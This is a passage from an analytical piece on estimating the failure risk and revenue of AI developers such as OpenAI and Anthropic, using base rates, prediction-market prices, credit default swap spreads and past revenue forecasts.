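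It makes more sense to choose the reference class by how the company is most likely to fail. Start-ups are the natural comparison if the main danger is that investors refuse to fund another year of losses, while the fibre companies fit better if the danger is a fixed bill that revenue can't cover. A careful forecaster would give the failure rate for at least two classes before adjusting for anything specific to the company, so that readers can see how much the estimate depends on the choice.

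Base rates also help show how bold a forecast is. Mallaby's bet in January 2026 that OpenAI would run out of money within 18 months implies a probability above 50%. Among borrowers in S&P's weakest group, rated CCC or C, 36% default within two years. Mallaby gave OpenAI a higher risk than that group's average, over a shorter period. The events differ, because Mallaby thought a richer company would probably absorb OpenAI, which need not involve a default. Still, such a high probability needs strong evidence about OpenAI in particular, beyond its large burn rate.

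No past company closely resembles an AI developer on this scale. According to Rolfes, OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025 and expected to burn about $27 billion in 2026 and $63 billion in 2027. Iridium's whole system cost about $10 billion in today's money, which OpenAI would burn in two months at the 2027 rate. Revenue growth this fast has no close precedent either. *Anthropic*, a companion analysis (Rolfes, 2026), puts Anthropic's run-rate revenue at $1 billion in late 2024 and $47 billion in May 2026, while the software company Salesforce took about 24 years to reach $30 billion.

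It isn't clear whether this unusual scale makes failure more or less likely. Among listed companies, larger ones fail less often, and Campbell and colleagues found that size mattered more the further ahead they looked. But the companies in their data did not need tens of billions of dollars a year from a few investors.

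## Can market prices be read as probabilities of failure?

Historical failure rates put OpenAI's five-year risk of failure anywhere from 6% to 63%, depending on which past companies it resembles. A prediction market price looks more exact. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a "yes" contract priced at 5 cents suggests a 5% chance. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying "yes", which raises the price, and anyone who thinks it is lower can buy "no", which lowers it. With enough informed traders and enough money, the price should settle near the best available estimate, but contracts on the survival of AI companies have attracted few informed traders and little money.

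### What the bankruptcy contracts cover

In November 2025 the prediction market Polymarket opened contracts on whether each of 15 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity, would go bankrupt. Under the rules in Polymarket's *Which companies announce bankruptcy before 2027?* (2025), a contract pays out if the company announces by December 31, 2026 that it has filed or will file for bankruptcy "of any variety", even if it never files. Polymarket accepts either an announcement from the company or its representatives or a consensus of credible reporting.

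A sale like Humane's or a rescue like Stability AI's would not meet these rules. If Microsoft bought OpenAI when OpenAI had two weeks of cash left, holders of "yes" contracts would get nothing, even though Mallaby's forecast that OpenAI would run out of money would count as correct. Among the AI companies that got into trouble in 2024 and 2025, only Builder.ai would clearly have qualified.

A company can also meet a contract's payout rules and stay in business. iRobot, a robot vacuum maker, was the only one of the 15 companies whose contract had paid out by mid-May 2026. It filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 under a plan that transferred ownership to its main manufacturer, and it kept selling vacuum cleaners.

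Polymarket's *OpenAI acquired before 2027?* (2025) is a separate contract on whether OpenAI will lose its independence. It pays out if OpenAI agrees to be acquired by the end of 2026, even if the deal later collapses. A merger in which another company absorbs OpenAI also qualifies. A deal like SpaceX's purchase of xAI would qualify, but one like Microsoft's with Inflection probably would not. The price on August 23 was 4%, after only $4,599 of trading in nine months.

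### Prices with almost no trading behind them

On May 13, 2026, PolymarketScan's *Will OpenAI announce bankruptcy before 2027?* showed a bankruptcy price of 2.9% for OpenAI and 23% for Anthropic. Read as probabilities, those prices made Anthropic about eight times as likely as OpenAI to go bankrupt within eight months. Two weeks later, Anthropic raised $65 billion. The table compares those prices with three later snapshots, the last two from Orrery's *Will OpenAI announce bankruptcy before 2027?* and *Will Anthropic announce bankruptcy before 2027?*. Of the other companies in the table, Rivian and Lucid make electric cars, and JetBlue is an airline.

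| Company | May 13 | May 15 | May 18 | June 14 | Total traded by May 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.9% | 6% | 5% | 5% | $10,713 |
| Anthropic | 23% | 8% | 8% | 7% | $4,496 |
| Perplexity | 10% | 41% | 43% | 14% | $0 |
| Rivian | 20% | 50% | 51% | 26% | $0 |
| JetBlue | Not given | 43% | 43% | 8% | $0 |
| Lucid | Not given | 51% | 49% | 4% | $96 |

The price of the Anthropic contract fell by almost two thirds in two days on only $20 of trading, which raised its total from $4,476 to $4,496. The price of the OpenAI contract doubled over the same two days with no recorded trading, as its total was $10,713 in both snapshots. The Perplexity and Rivian contracts had prices of 41% and 50%, although nobody had ever traded either one.

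A contract can have a price without trades because the displayed percentage is usually the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. Suppose the highest offer to buy "yes" on Anthropic is 2 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 44 cents. The site would show 23%, even if nobody thinks the chance is 23%. If one person then offers to sell at 14 cents, the midpoint drops to 8%. These offers are invented, but they would produce exactly the fall in Anthropic's price, with no news and no trade. A market whose only offers are to buy at 1 cent and to sell at 99 cents would show 50%.

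The gap between the two offers also means that people can disagree about the risk without affecting the price. On May 18, the gap for OpenAI was 4.5 cents around a midpoint of 5 cents, so "yes" cost about 7.25 cents to buy and could be sold for about 2.75 cents. Neither someone who thought the risk was 3% nor someone who thought it was 7% had a reason to trade.

Most of the few trades were tiny. Struct's *which companies announce bankruptcy before 2027*, a log of individual trades, shows Perplexity contracts trading on May 20 at 20 or 21 cents, about a dollar's worth at a time. Two days earlier, the displayed price had been 43%. For OpenAI, Struct counted 206 traders and 552 transactions by June 12, and ten of the 13 latest "yes" trades were worth less than a dollar. A contract on whether Bitcoin would be above $66,000 that day had drawn $443,000, more than 40 times what the OpenAI contract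 had drawn in seven months.

Professional traders have little reason to correct prices in such a small market. A trader who was sure that Anthropic's true risk was 1% and found $200 worth of "no" contracts on offer at 77 cents could buy about 260 of them, for an expected profit of $57. The time spent reading the rules and setting up an account would be worth more than that.

By mid-June the prices for OpenAI and Anthropic had settled at 5% and 7%. These prices may not reflect agreement among traders, because neither contract had traded in the previous 24 hours and the gap between Anthropic's bid and ask prices was still 4.9 cents. As of early December, neither company had announced a bankruptcy.

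### How interest keeps low prices up

More trading would remove some of this noise, but low prices would still tend to overstate the probability of failure because a trader's money is tied up until the contract pays.

On May 13, "yes" on OpenAI was at 2.9 cents, so "no" cost 97.1 cents and would pay $1 at the end of December if OpenAI had not announced a bankruptcy. That is a gain of 3.0% over 232 days, or roughly 4.7% a year. If government bonds pay 5% a year, close to what long-term US bonds paid in October 2026, even someone who is certain that OpenAI will survive does better with bonds and has no reason to buy "no" and push the "yes" price lower. If 2.9 cents was the midpoint between the bid and ask prices, "no" cost a little more than 97.1 cents and the return was lower.

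The same reasoning gives a range of prices that a trader would leave alone. Let p be the trader's estimate of the probability, r the yearly interest rate, and T the time to the deadline in years. The trader will pay at most p/(1 + rT) for "yes" and at most (1 − p)/(1 + rT) for "no". Since the two contracts together pay $1, the trader stays out whenever

p/(1 + rT) ≤ price of "yes" ≤ 1 − (1 − p)/(1 + rT)

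If cash earns 5% interest and the contract has 232 days left, a trader who thinks bankruptcy is impossible has no reason to trade at any price up to 3.1%. A trader who puts the risk at 1% has no reason to trade at prices from just under 1% to about 4%. A price of 2.9% is therefore compatible with any estimate of the risk from zero to 3%.

Interest explains why nobody corrects the price after people buy "yes", but not why they buy it. Those buyers must think bankruptcy is plausible, enjoy betting at long odds, or want protection against bankruptcy.

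The effect is larger for longer contracts. At 5% annual interest, $1 in five years is worth 78 cents today, so a trader who is certain that a company will survive won't pay more than 78 cents for "no". A five-year bankruptcy contract could stay at 20% even if every serious trader thought the event impossible. Prediction markets are therefore least informative over long periods, which matter most for a company with multi-year spending commitments. Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, reduces the problem by paying interest on open positions.

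Interest matters much less close to the deadline. On October 10, 2026, Polymarket's contract on whether the "AI bubble" would burst by the end of the year was priced at 6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). With 82 days left, buying "no" at 94 cents would return 6.4% if the bubble didn't burst, or about 28% a year. Interest could account for only about one of the six percentage points. The rest was some mixture of real risk, overpricing and the difficulty of saying when a bubble has burst.

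AI shares can fall a long way without meeting a contract's definition of a burst bubble, so 24/7 Wall St. was wrong to read the price as a 94% chance that "the AI trade holds through December". The Nasdaq Composite index lost 4.5% the next week.

### Do prediction markets overprice unlikely events?

Traders also tend to pay too much for unlikely outcomes, which economists call the favourite-longshot bias. They first noticed it at racecourses, where a dollar bet on an outsider loses much more on average than a dollar bet on a favourite. People may overestimate small chances, or they may enjoy holding a ticket that could pay 20 times its price.

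The bias is strong on Kalshi. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025), in *Makers and Takers*, studied more than 300,000 contracts there. Prices were informative and became more accurate as the deadline approached. But buyers who paid less than 10 cents for a contract lost over 60% of their money on average, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit.

A loss of 60% means the events happened less than half as often as the prices implied. For example, contracts bought at 5 cents break even if 5% of them pay out, and lose 60% if only 2% do. The same correction would reduce the mid-June prices from 5% to about 2% for OpenAI and from 7% to just under 3% for Anthropic. This is only a rough guide, because many Kalshi contracts concern sport, the weather or market prices and last days or hours, whereas the bankruptcy contracts last more than a year and attract far less trading.

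The evidence from Polymarket is more favourable. *Exploring Decentralized Prediction Markets* (Reichenbach and Walther, 2025) analysed about 124 million trades and found that prices were close to how often the events happened. It found no general bias towards longshots, although traders leaned somewhat towards "yes". If that result holds for bankruptcies, the Kalshi correction is too large. But the result mostly reflects busy markets on elections, sport and cryptocurrency, so it is almost no guide to a contract with 552 transactions.

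More money in a prediction market does not guarantee more accurate prices. In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang (2025) examined over 2,500 political contracts from the last five weeks of the 2024 American election campaign. They judged that 93% of the markets on PredictIt, a small exchange that limited how much each person could bet, did better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, by far the largest of the three. The exchanges didn't all offer the same questions, so the ranking is less certain.

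### Forecasts of Anthropic's stock-market listing

The bankruptcy contracts have no results yet for frontier developers, but the contracts on Anthropic's listing do, and those attracted much more money. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) recorded Polymarket's prices on September 3. Anthropic listed on November 19 and ended its first day worth about $1.75 trillion, as the Associated Press reported.

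| Question | Price on September 3 | Did it happen? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing by September 15 | 0.4% | No | 0.000 |
| Listing by September 30 | 7.0% | No | 0.005 |
| Listing by October 15 | 57.5% | No | 0.331 |
| Listing by October 31 | 88.5% | No | 0.783 |
| Listing by December 31 | 95.5% | Yes | 0.002 |
| Anthropic lists before OpenAI | 95.25% | Yes | 0.002 |
| First-day value of at least $2 trillion | About 60% | No | 0.360 |
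| **Average** | | | **0.21** |

That Brier score is only slightly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% to every question. Most of the error comes from the October 31 contract, which wasn't thinly traded, with a volume of $621,800.

AllMind's account of the listing rules helps explain the miss. An American company must publish its prospectus at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. By early September, Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft but had not published a prospectus. It could still list in October if it published one within a few weeks, and traders evidently expected it to. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, which was too late.

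Traders then overcorrected. On Polymarket's *Anthropic IPO by __?*, the price for a listing by December 31 had fallen to 68% on November 5, although the prospectus was public and the company was aiming for mid-November. The price for a listing by November 19, the day Anthropic listed, was 23%. The contracts had attracted $6.5 million in total, but only about $15,000 of that was on the November 19 date. For November 23, "yes" cost 62 cents and "no" cost 65 cents, so buying both meant paying $1.27 for a guaranteed $1. The site displayed 49%, the midpoint between 62 cents and the 35 cents that the "no" price implied for "yes".

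#### One page, three probabilities

Even a more heavily traded contract can show several different probabilities at once. On November 4, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* displayed a 65.5% chance that the offer price would value the company at between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion. Elsewhere the same page showed 68% and 62.8%. Most of the difference comes from the gap between the buying and selling prices. "Yes" cost 68.3 cents and "no" cost 37.3 cents, so a seller of "yes" could get 62.7 cents, and the midpoint between the buying and selling prices of "yes" was 65.5 cents. Buying "yes" on all eight possible outcomes would have cost $1.14, although exactly one of them had to pay $1.

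The sum of the prices affects the probabilities read from such a table. In September, the prices for the ranges of Anthropic's first-day value added up to about 103%. Dividing each price by that total lowers the chance of at least $2 trillion only slightly, from 60.5% to 58.5%. The correction would be large with buying prices that add up to 114%.

#### How many shares does Anthropic have?

The contracts on Anthropic's value also had a problem with their resolution criteria. Market value is the share price times the number of shares, and reports disagreed about the number of shares. All of them put the closing price at about $97, but the Associated Press valued the company at $1.75 trillion, while Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, reported $1.3 trillion. At $97.17 a share, those values imply about 18 billion and 13.4 billion shares, respectively.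 The larger count probably includes shares that Anthropic had promised to staff or investors but not yet issued.

Traders were late to notice that the valuation depended on which share count was used. On the morning of the listing, Duprey (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Odds Just Collapsed to 28%*, reported that the odds of a $1.5 trillion valuation had fallen sharply to 28%, and attributed the drop to a detail of the share count. Anthropic had just sold shares above its announced price range, which was good news for its value. Whether 28% was a good forecast depends on the share count, because the company easily passed $1.5 trillion on the larger count but fell well short on the smaller one.

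The accuracy of the September forecast also depends on which figure is used for the outcome. Traders had put 26.5% on a first-day value between $1.75 trillion and $2 trillion, 12% on the range just below, and 2.3% on the range from $1.25 trillion to $1.5 trillion. The outcome was either on the border between the first two ranges or inside the third, so the forecasters either came fairly close or missed badly, for reasons unrelated to how well they understood Anthropic's business. With either figure, the value fell short of $2 trillion, though traders had put 60% on it reaching at least that much.

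### Why two misses do not settle calibration

If market prices are well calibrated, outcomes priced at 88.5% and 60% should fail to happen 11.5% and 40% of the time, respectively. If the two misses had been independent, the chance of both would have been 0.115 × 0.40, or about 5%, which would be weak evidence that the prices were poorly calibrated.

But the two weren't independent. Investors became warier of AI companies in the autumn, which could both delay a listing and lower the value of the shares, so the chance of missing both was higher than 5%. The seven questions in the table are closer to one or two independent tests than to seven.

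Choosing examples after the event can also make prediction markets look more accurate than they are. In early March 2026 the US Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with the government. Polymarket's price for Anthropic reaching a valuation of $500 billion during 2026 fell from 90% to 76% and then recovered to 83%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Anthropic passed $500 billion in May, so the traders who ignored the scare were right. A record containing only this question and "Anthropic lists before OpenAI" would make the markets look highly accurate.

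The same article describes a contract on another exchange, Ventuals, that tracked Anthropic's expected value at its listing. That value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion and then returned to $550 billion. The offer price eight months later valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, almost three times as much. The first market's forecast that the value would exceed a threshold was correct, but a yes-or-no forecast can be correct even when traders greatly underestimate the value.

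Testing calibration takes many separate questions. If events priced at 88.5% happened only 80% of the time, an observer would need about 60 to 90 independent contracts at that price to detect the difference with reasonable confidence. Telling a true rate of 2% from a stated 5% would take 100 to 200. There are far fewer frontier developers than that, so nobody can directly check the calibration of bankruptcy prices for them. Anyone who trusts those prices has to assume that they are about as well calibrated as prices on other subjects.

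### Swings in the contracts on OpenAI

Prices on OpenAI's listing have also moved a long way. In August 2026, the price of a Polymarket contract on OpenAI not listing by the end of the year was about 80%, which left about 20% for a listing. Altman then said that a 2026 listing made no sense amid concerns about AI safety. By October 19, Kalshi's price for an official announcement of a listing in 2026 was 3%, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi Traders Put Anthropic's 2026 IPO Announcement Odds at 75%* (2026). In a working market, the price should fall after a statement like Altman's, and OpenAI has since postponed its listing to 2027.

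The commentary that accompanies prices is less trustworthy than the prices. Polymarket's *openai ipo closing market cap* carried an automatically generated note that the "no listing" price had dipped to 80% after reports of a possible delay, although such reports should have pushed that price up.

Kalshi's other contracts show that a price can stay near 50% for a while and then fall sharply. The payments company Plaid and the payroll company Deel had reached roughly 50% for an announcement in 2026, and Databricks, a data company, had gone higher. In October the three stood at 10%, 3% and 1%. Anthropic was the only one of 23 companies above 50%, at 75%, and it did list. Kalshi counted the regulator's approval of the prospectus, the setting of a price, or an exchange's assignment of a ticker symbol as an announcement, even before trading began, so its 75% was not directly comparable with Polymarket's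 prices for a completed listing.

Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, had a contract much closer to the question of failure. *OpenAI collapses or gets acquired before IPO?* fell from 32% on November 24, 2025 to 5% on March 8, 2026. OpenAI's actual risk is very unlikely to have fallen sixfold in those 15 weeks, especially as Mallaby's forecast of its failure appeared during them. The number of traders rose from six to 13 over the same period, and a single new trader can move a market that small a long way.

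The contract's rules are also poor. It pays out if OpenAI becomes insolvent, closes or agrees to be acquired before its listing, but also if it files for a listing and then withdraws. A rich company that withdrew its filing to stay private would count as a collapse. This could happen, since OpenAI submitted a confidential prospectus in June 2026 and then postponed its listing. One user pointed out in the comments that the rules do not cover a company that never files.

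Manifold's March price of 5% is also hard to reconcile with Polymarket's mid-May price of 5% or 6%. Almost any OpenAI bankruptcy in 2026 would come before the company's listing, so Manifold's event includes nearly everything in Polymarket's, plus acquisitions, withdrawn listings and later years. Manifold's price should therefore have been much higher. At least one of the prices was wrong, and with so few traders, both could easily have been.

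Manifold's *Which of these AI companies will shut down first?* gave 11% each to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and 34% to Perplexity, with four traders. The 11% is not OpenAI's chance of closing, because the contract covers only which company closes first. The figures therefore have to add up to about 100%, and they would be the same whether the risk of closure was high or tiny.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids several of these problems because its forecasters submit probabilities and are scored later, instead of trading. They have no money tied up and face no gap between buying and selling prices. But a question about one company's bankruptcy still produces only one result, and forecasters who risk only their score may not update their forecasts for months.

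### Credit default swaps

Investors with billions of dollars at stake use a different instrument, the credit default swap, which insures against a borrower's default. The buyer pays a yearly premium, called the spread, which is a percentage of the debt insured. If the borrower goes bankrupt or misses a payment, the seller covers the loss. These contracts trade in far larger amounts than anything on Polymarket, and their prices imply a chance of default.

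The loss is usually less than the whole debt because creditors get something back. The recovery rate is the share they recover, and traders commonly assume 40% for ordinary unsecured bonds. If the yearly chance of default is p, the spread is s and the recovery rate is R, the seller breaks even when the premium equals the expected loss:

s ≈ p × (1 − R), so p ≈ s / (1 − R)

Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, is the best-known example in AI. In late November 2025, insuring its debt for five years cost about 1.25% a year, according to ICE Data Services. A lender who insured $10 million of Oracle bonds would have paid $125,000 a year and received about $6 million if Oracle defaulted. The implied chance of default is 0.0125 / 0.60, or about 2.1% a year. Over five years, that is 1 − 0.979^5, or about 10%.

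The implied probability of default depends on the assumed recovery rate, which nobody knows before a default. The same spread would imply a 1.6% chance of default each year if creditors recovered 20% of what they were owed, and 3.1% if they recovered 60%.

#### Why the result is too high

Defaults tend to cluster in recessions and crashes, when the seller of a swap is also losing money on other investments and can least afford to pay. A seller who expects to lose $60,000 a year on average may therefore charge $125,000 a year. The difference is a risk premium, which the formula wrongly counts as extra probability of default.

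Hull, Predescu and White (2005), in *Bond Prices, Default Probabilities and Risk Premiums*, compared the default rates implied by bond prices with the rates at which companies had actually defaulted. For companies that the rating agency Moody's graded Baa, the lowest group above speculative grade, bond prices implied a default rate of 2.38% a year, about five times the historical rate of 0.47%. For B-rated companies, which are much riskier, the implied rate was 9.0%, only 1.2 times the historical rate of 7.5%.

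| | Implied by bond prices | Historical | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.28% | 0.13% | 9.8 |
| Baa | 2.38% | 0.47% | 5.1 |
| Ba | 5.07% | 2.40% | 2.1 |
| B | 9.02% | 7.49% | 1.2 |

Oracle was in the Baa group in late 2025. Dividing its implied annual risk of 2.1% by five gives about 0.4%, or 2% over five years instead of 10%. This correction is crude because the ratios come from bonds rather than swaps, an earlier period, and averages over many companies. Oracle was also borrowing unusually fast, so its true risk may have been well above the historical average for its rating.

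Demand for protection can raise the spread further, even if the chance of default stays the same. Few investors can insure directly against OpenAI's failure, because OpenAI has raised most of its money by selling shares. In 2025 some investors bought swaps on Oracle instead, as a general bet against the AI boom.

These reasons suggest treating a swap-implied probability as an upper limit, but it can be too low if investors collectively underestimate the risk. In early 2007, insuring the debt of the investment bank Lehman Brothers cost less than 0.5% a year, which implied a default risk of under 1% a year. Lehman went bankrupt in September 2008. One bankruptcy doesn't prove the price was wrong, but such insurance was also cheap for almost every other large bank at the time, and many soon needed rescuing.

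#### From Oracle to OpenAI

Estimates of OpenAI's chance of failure based on Oracle's chance of default depend heavily on the assumptions used. Oracle had signed a contract worth about $300 billion to supply OpenAI with computing capacity, so OpenAI's failure would hurt it badly. Suppose Oracle's chance of default over five years would be 25% if OpenAI failed and 2% otherwise. If Oracle's overall chance of default were 10%, OpenAI's chance of failure would be (10 − 2) / (25 − 2), or 35%. It would be 17% if Oracle's chance of default after OpenAI's failure were 50% instead of 25%. And it would be zero if Oracle's true overall chance of default were only 2%, as the correction for risk premiums suggests.

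The swap price can't be used to decide between these answers, because they depend on guesses about how Oracle would cope without its largest customer. A rise in Oracle's spread is more useful as a warning. If it rises much faster than the spreads of other companies with the same rating, lenders have become more worried about either Oracle's debts or the customers whose payments are supposed to cover them. A forecaster should then find out which.

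## How well has the revenue of AI companies been forecast?

How long an AI company's cash lasts depends heavily on its revenue over the next year, which neither past failure rates nor swap prices show. Larkspur, the invented developer, started with $900 million in cash, monthly costs of $80 million and monthly revenue of $30 million. If costs stay flat and revenue grows 3% a month, Larkspur runs out of cash in month 25. If revenue grows 6% a month instead, it breaks even in month 18, after using $514 million, and never runs out.

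Costs rarely stay flat, though, because an AI developer needs more computing capacity to serve more customers. If Larkspur's costs grow 3% a month, doubling its revenue growth lets it survive only three months longer.

| Revenue growth | Costs stay flat | Costs grow 3% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a month | Runs out in month 25 | Runs out in month 15 |
| 6% a month | Never runs out | Runs out in month 18 |

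Forecasting whether an AI company will survive requires forecasting both its revenue and its costs. The public record is better for revenue than for costs, and most of it concerns OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The AI Digest survey

From November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers for forecasts about 2025. Of the 421 respondents, 317 forecast the combined publicly reported annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by the end of the year. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion, according to an analysis by AI Digest and the research group Epoch AI.

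Respondents were also overconfident. Of the 111 who gave a valid range that they thought 80% likely to contain the outcome, only 58% gave a range that did. That was the lowest share among the seven questions for which Epoch AI published such figures, and the share on the other six was between 70% and 87%. But all 111 ranges concern the same outcome, so they are only a single test of calibration.

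Scepticism about AI doesn't explain the error. Half the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and most of their median forecasts of AI test scores were close. They expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the actual top score was 40.7%. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third overall in the survey, predicted revenue of only about $17 billion.

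Part of the error came from an outdated baseline. AI Digest told respondents that the three companies' annualized revenue was $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the baseline respondents saw, while actual revenue grew to about 4.8 times the correct baseline. If respondents made their forecasts by multiplying the figure they were given, the outdated baseline and the underestimate of growth contributed about equally to the error.

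Epoch AI put more weight on growth. Many respondents who explained their answers expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

Some people may also have confused annualized revenue with revenue for the whole year, which is much lower when a company is growing fast. Cotra did, but concluded in a review of these forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the misreading had not changed the forecast, because it came from multiplying AI Digest's baseline.

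Metaculus ran the same question as the survey. *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) shows an estimate of $29.8 billion from 13 forecasters, which is within 2% of the outcome and far closer than the survey's estimate. However, this is probably the last estimate before the question closed. Forecasters could update their answers until December 31, 2025, and by then they could read reports of most of the year's growth. A fair comparison with the survey would use the estimate from December 9, 2024, when Metaculus took a snapshot for scoring.

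### Expectations for December 2026

Cotra forecast combined annualized revenue of $110 billion for December 2026, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. Cotra described this as roughly a fivefold increase, but $110 billion is 3.6 times the December 2025 figure of $30.5 billion.

Whether $110 billion was too low depends on how one adds up the companies' revenue. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, reports Anthropic's figure for October 31. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives the latest figure for OpenAI. The two companies count sales through cloud partners differently, so the sum mixes two methods. The table leaves out xAI, now part of SpaceX; including it would raise every total.

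| Method | Anthropic | OpenAI | Total | Cotra's $110 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest figures as each company counts them | $81 billion | $50 billion | $131 billion | 16% too low |
| Full value of partner sales for both | $81 billion | $70 billion | $151 billion | 27% too low |
| Third-quarter revenue times four | $68 billion | $40 billion | $108 billion | 2% too high |

Cotra forecast December's revenue times twelve, so the last row is not a proper way to score the forecast. The total falls well inside Cotra's range under all three methods, but that range was much wider than most people give for a forecast one year ahead.

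Anthropic calculates its run rate by adding 13 times its last 28 days of usage fees to 12 times a month of subscription fees. According to Ehsan, the company warns in its prospectus that the result can vary with holidays and can include money from customers it later finds have broken its rules. Nobody outside the company has verified the figure.

xAI causes a different problem. It bought the social network X after the AI Digest survey had closed, and AI Digest decided to estimate xAI's revenue from AI alone when scoring the answers. The 2025 outcome is therefore partly an estimate as well.

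### FutureSearch's forecasts for OpenAI

The forecasting company FutureSearch has published several rounds of estimates for OpenAI. In June 2024, after reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached $3.4 billion, FutureSearch estimated how many people paid for each version of ChatGPT. Three months later, The Information reported on a leaked email in which OpenAI's chief operating officer gave some of those numbers. FutureSearch's *OpenAI's Financials* compares its estimates with the numbers in the email.

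FutureSearch had estimated that ChatGPT Plus, the main consumer plan, had 7.7 million subscribers in June. The email gave a figure of more than 10 million for September, which is consistent with that estimate if subscriptions grew about 9% a month. FutureSearch also estimated that OpenAI earned about $500 million a year from developers who built its models into their own products. Later disclosures supported that figure over The Information's earlier report of $1 billion.

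FutureSearch's estimates for business customers were much worse. It estimated that ChatGPT Teams, a plan for small groups, had 900,000 subscribers, and it now thinks the number was about 100,000. It still calls its estimate of 1.2 million for ChatGPT Enterprise "possibly accurate", but that is hard to believe because the email, sent three months after the estimate, gave a total of one million for all the higher-priced plans.

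These were estimates of the present, which are easier to make than forecasts. In May 2025, when OpenAI's run-rate revenue was about $8 billion, FutureSearch forecast that it would reach $39 billion by mid-2027, with an 80% range of $11 billion to $70 billion. OpenAI passed $39 billion by August 2026, ten months early. FutureSearch now marks the forecast as superseded, although OpenAI's $50 billion is still inside the range.

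The forecast range has held up better than the reasons behind it. In the $11 billion scenario of FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025), competitors overtake OpenAI and OpenAI's revenue peaks in 2026. Anthropic's revenue did overtake OpenAI's that year, but OpenAI's still grew strongly because customers were spending much more on AI in total.

FutureSearch has repeatedly revised its mid-2027 forecast since June 2026. The medians below come mainly from the list of changes in FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and IPO Valuation*. The last column shows how fast revenue would have to grow from the latest known run rate to reach the median.

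| Forecast made | Latest known run rate | Median for mid-2027 | Growth needed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $8 billion | $39 billion | 6% |
| June 2026 | $25 billion | $42 billion | 4% |
| August 29, 2026 | Just over $40 billion | $66 billion | 5% |
| October 2026 | $50 billion | $92 billion | 7% |
| November 2026 | $50 billion | $95 billion | 7% |

FutureSearch's median forecast more than doubled between June and November. Some of the increase was unavoidable because OpenAI's run rate had also doubled, but FutureSearch also raised its estimate of future growth. In June, it assumed slow growth after OpenAI's run rate had stayed near $25 billion for several months. In the autumn, it assumed fast growth after a surge in which revenue grew more than 20% in July alone. FutureSearch may have expected each recent trend to last longer than it did.

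OpenAI's run rate then stopped growing again. It was about $50 billion at the end of November, EconoTimes reported, the same as two months earlier. To reach $95 billion by the end of June 2027, it would now have to grow almost 10% a month. FutureSearch's current 80% range is $64 billion to $145 billion, and reaching even the bottom of that range would require growth of 3.6% a month.

FutureSearch helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress, and in 2025 it examined whether a leading developer could pay for the research the scenario describes. Its *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* concluded that OpenAI could reach $100 billion in revenue by mid-2027 only if about two thirds of it came from agents, AI systems that do much of a worker's job by themselves. Revenue from agents would have had to grow 125-fold in about two years. FutureSearch's median forecast for the same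 date is now $95 billion.

### The companies' own projections

OpenAI's projections for 2025 were much more accurate than the survey, though too low. In September 2024 it expected revenue of $11.6 billion for 2025, and by the following spring it had raised this to $12.7 billion. Actual revenue was $13.07 billion. AI Digest had shown its respondents the $11.6 billion projection and noted that it implied a higher run rate by the end of the year. So their median forecast of $16 billion for three companies combined was little more than OpenAI's plan implied for OpenAI alone.

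OpenAI did worse against its targets in 2026. It missed monthly revenue targets early in the year, according to a Reuters report that FutureSearch cites, and ChatGPT stayed at about 900 million weekly users, short of the company's target of a billion. Revenue then rose nearly 50% in the third quarter as demand grew for newer models and business products, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. But by the end of November, EconoTimes reported, quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's internal projections.

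OpenAI's 2026 revenue may still come close to its forecast. In September the company expected about $36 billion for the year. It took in $5.7 billion, $6.7 billion and $10 billion in the first three quarters. If its annualized run rate stays at $50 billion, it will take in another $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter. The total would then be $34.9 billion, about 3% below the forecast.

#### The missing $20 billion

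OpenAI's reported run rate dropped from $70 billion to $50 billion in October 2026, which looked like a failed forecast or worse. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* relayed the claim that the new figure was $20 billion less than investors "had been led to believe".

*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) attributes the $70 billion figure to an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method of counting partner sales, because investors wanted a number they could compare directly with Anthropic's. Both methods comply with American accounting rules.

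On this account, OpenAI lost no sales and the $20 billion should not count as a forecasting error, but it does make forecasts harder to score. A prediction of $60 billion for the end of September would have been 20% too high by OpenAI's method and 14% too low by Anthropic's. Forecasters therefore need to state in advance how they will count partner sales, so that they can't later choose whichever method makes their forecast look more accurate.

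#### Anthropic's growth

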